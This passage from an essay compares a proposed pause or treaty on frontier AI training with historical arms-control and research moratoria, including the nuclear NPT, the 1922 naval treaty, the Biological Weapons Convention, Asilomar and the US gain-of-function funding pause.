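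The comparison with nuclear inspections works well for finding and counting chips but less well for deciding how many are dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. That amount doesn't change much, while the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls several-fold every year. Plutonium also has few civilian uses, whereas chips that serve a hospital can also train a model. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, others can copy it.

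The Non-Proliferation Treaty could also survive some failures. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, but the treaty still helped to keep the number of nuclear states low. Scher and colleagues argue that even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, while an AI treaty would ask those leading in AI to stop first.

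The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is closer in that respect, because it limited the size of warships that the leading powers had not yet built. It ended in 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave. The limits on battleships held reasonably well at first, but navies then competed to build cruisers, which the treaty restricted much less. AI developers facing a limit on training could similarly put more effort into improving algorithms or use more computing power for each answer.

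The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. After joining in the 1970s, the country ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

The Asilomar scientists voluntarily halted only a few kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and they did so before anyone was hurt. The guidelines that followed required stronger containment for riskier work and prohibited some of the most dangerous experiments. Officials relaxed the rules over the next few years as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

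A short pause did little harm to the biologists, who had much less to lose than AI companies do. Most of the researchers worked at universities, depended on public grants and had no products to sell. Genentech, the first major company based on gene splicing, was founded in 1976, after the halt ended. A funding agency could also penalise researchers who broke the later rules. Frontier AI developers have investors, customers and enough money to work without government grants.

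The government used its power more directly in the virus-research pause. In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for certain experiments and asked researchers to suspend existing ones voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health later exempted some projects, mainly because they were useful for public health. An advisory board and outside consultants studied the risks and benefits, and in December 2017 the government began accepting proposals again, subject to a special review.

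Nobody had proved by then that the research was safe, but the government ended the pause because it had a procedure for judging each project. That condition is much easier to meet than the scientific consensus that many supporters of an AI pause want. The pause applied only to work with American federal funding, so private and foreign laboratories could continue, and an equivalent rule for AI would barely affect the frontier companies. The new procedure did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.
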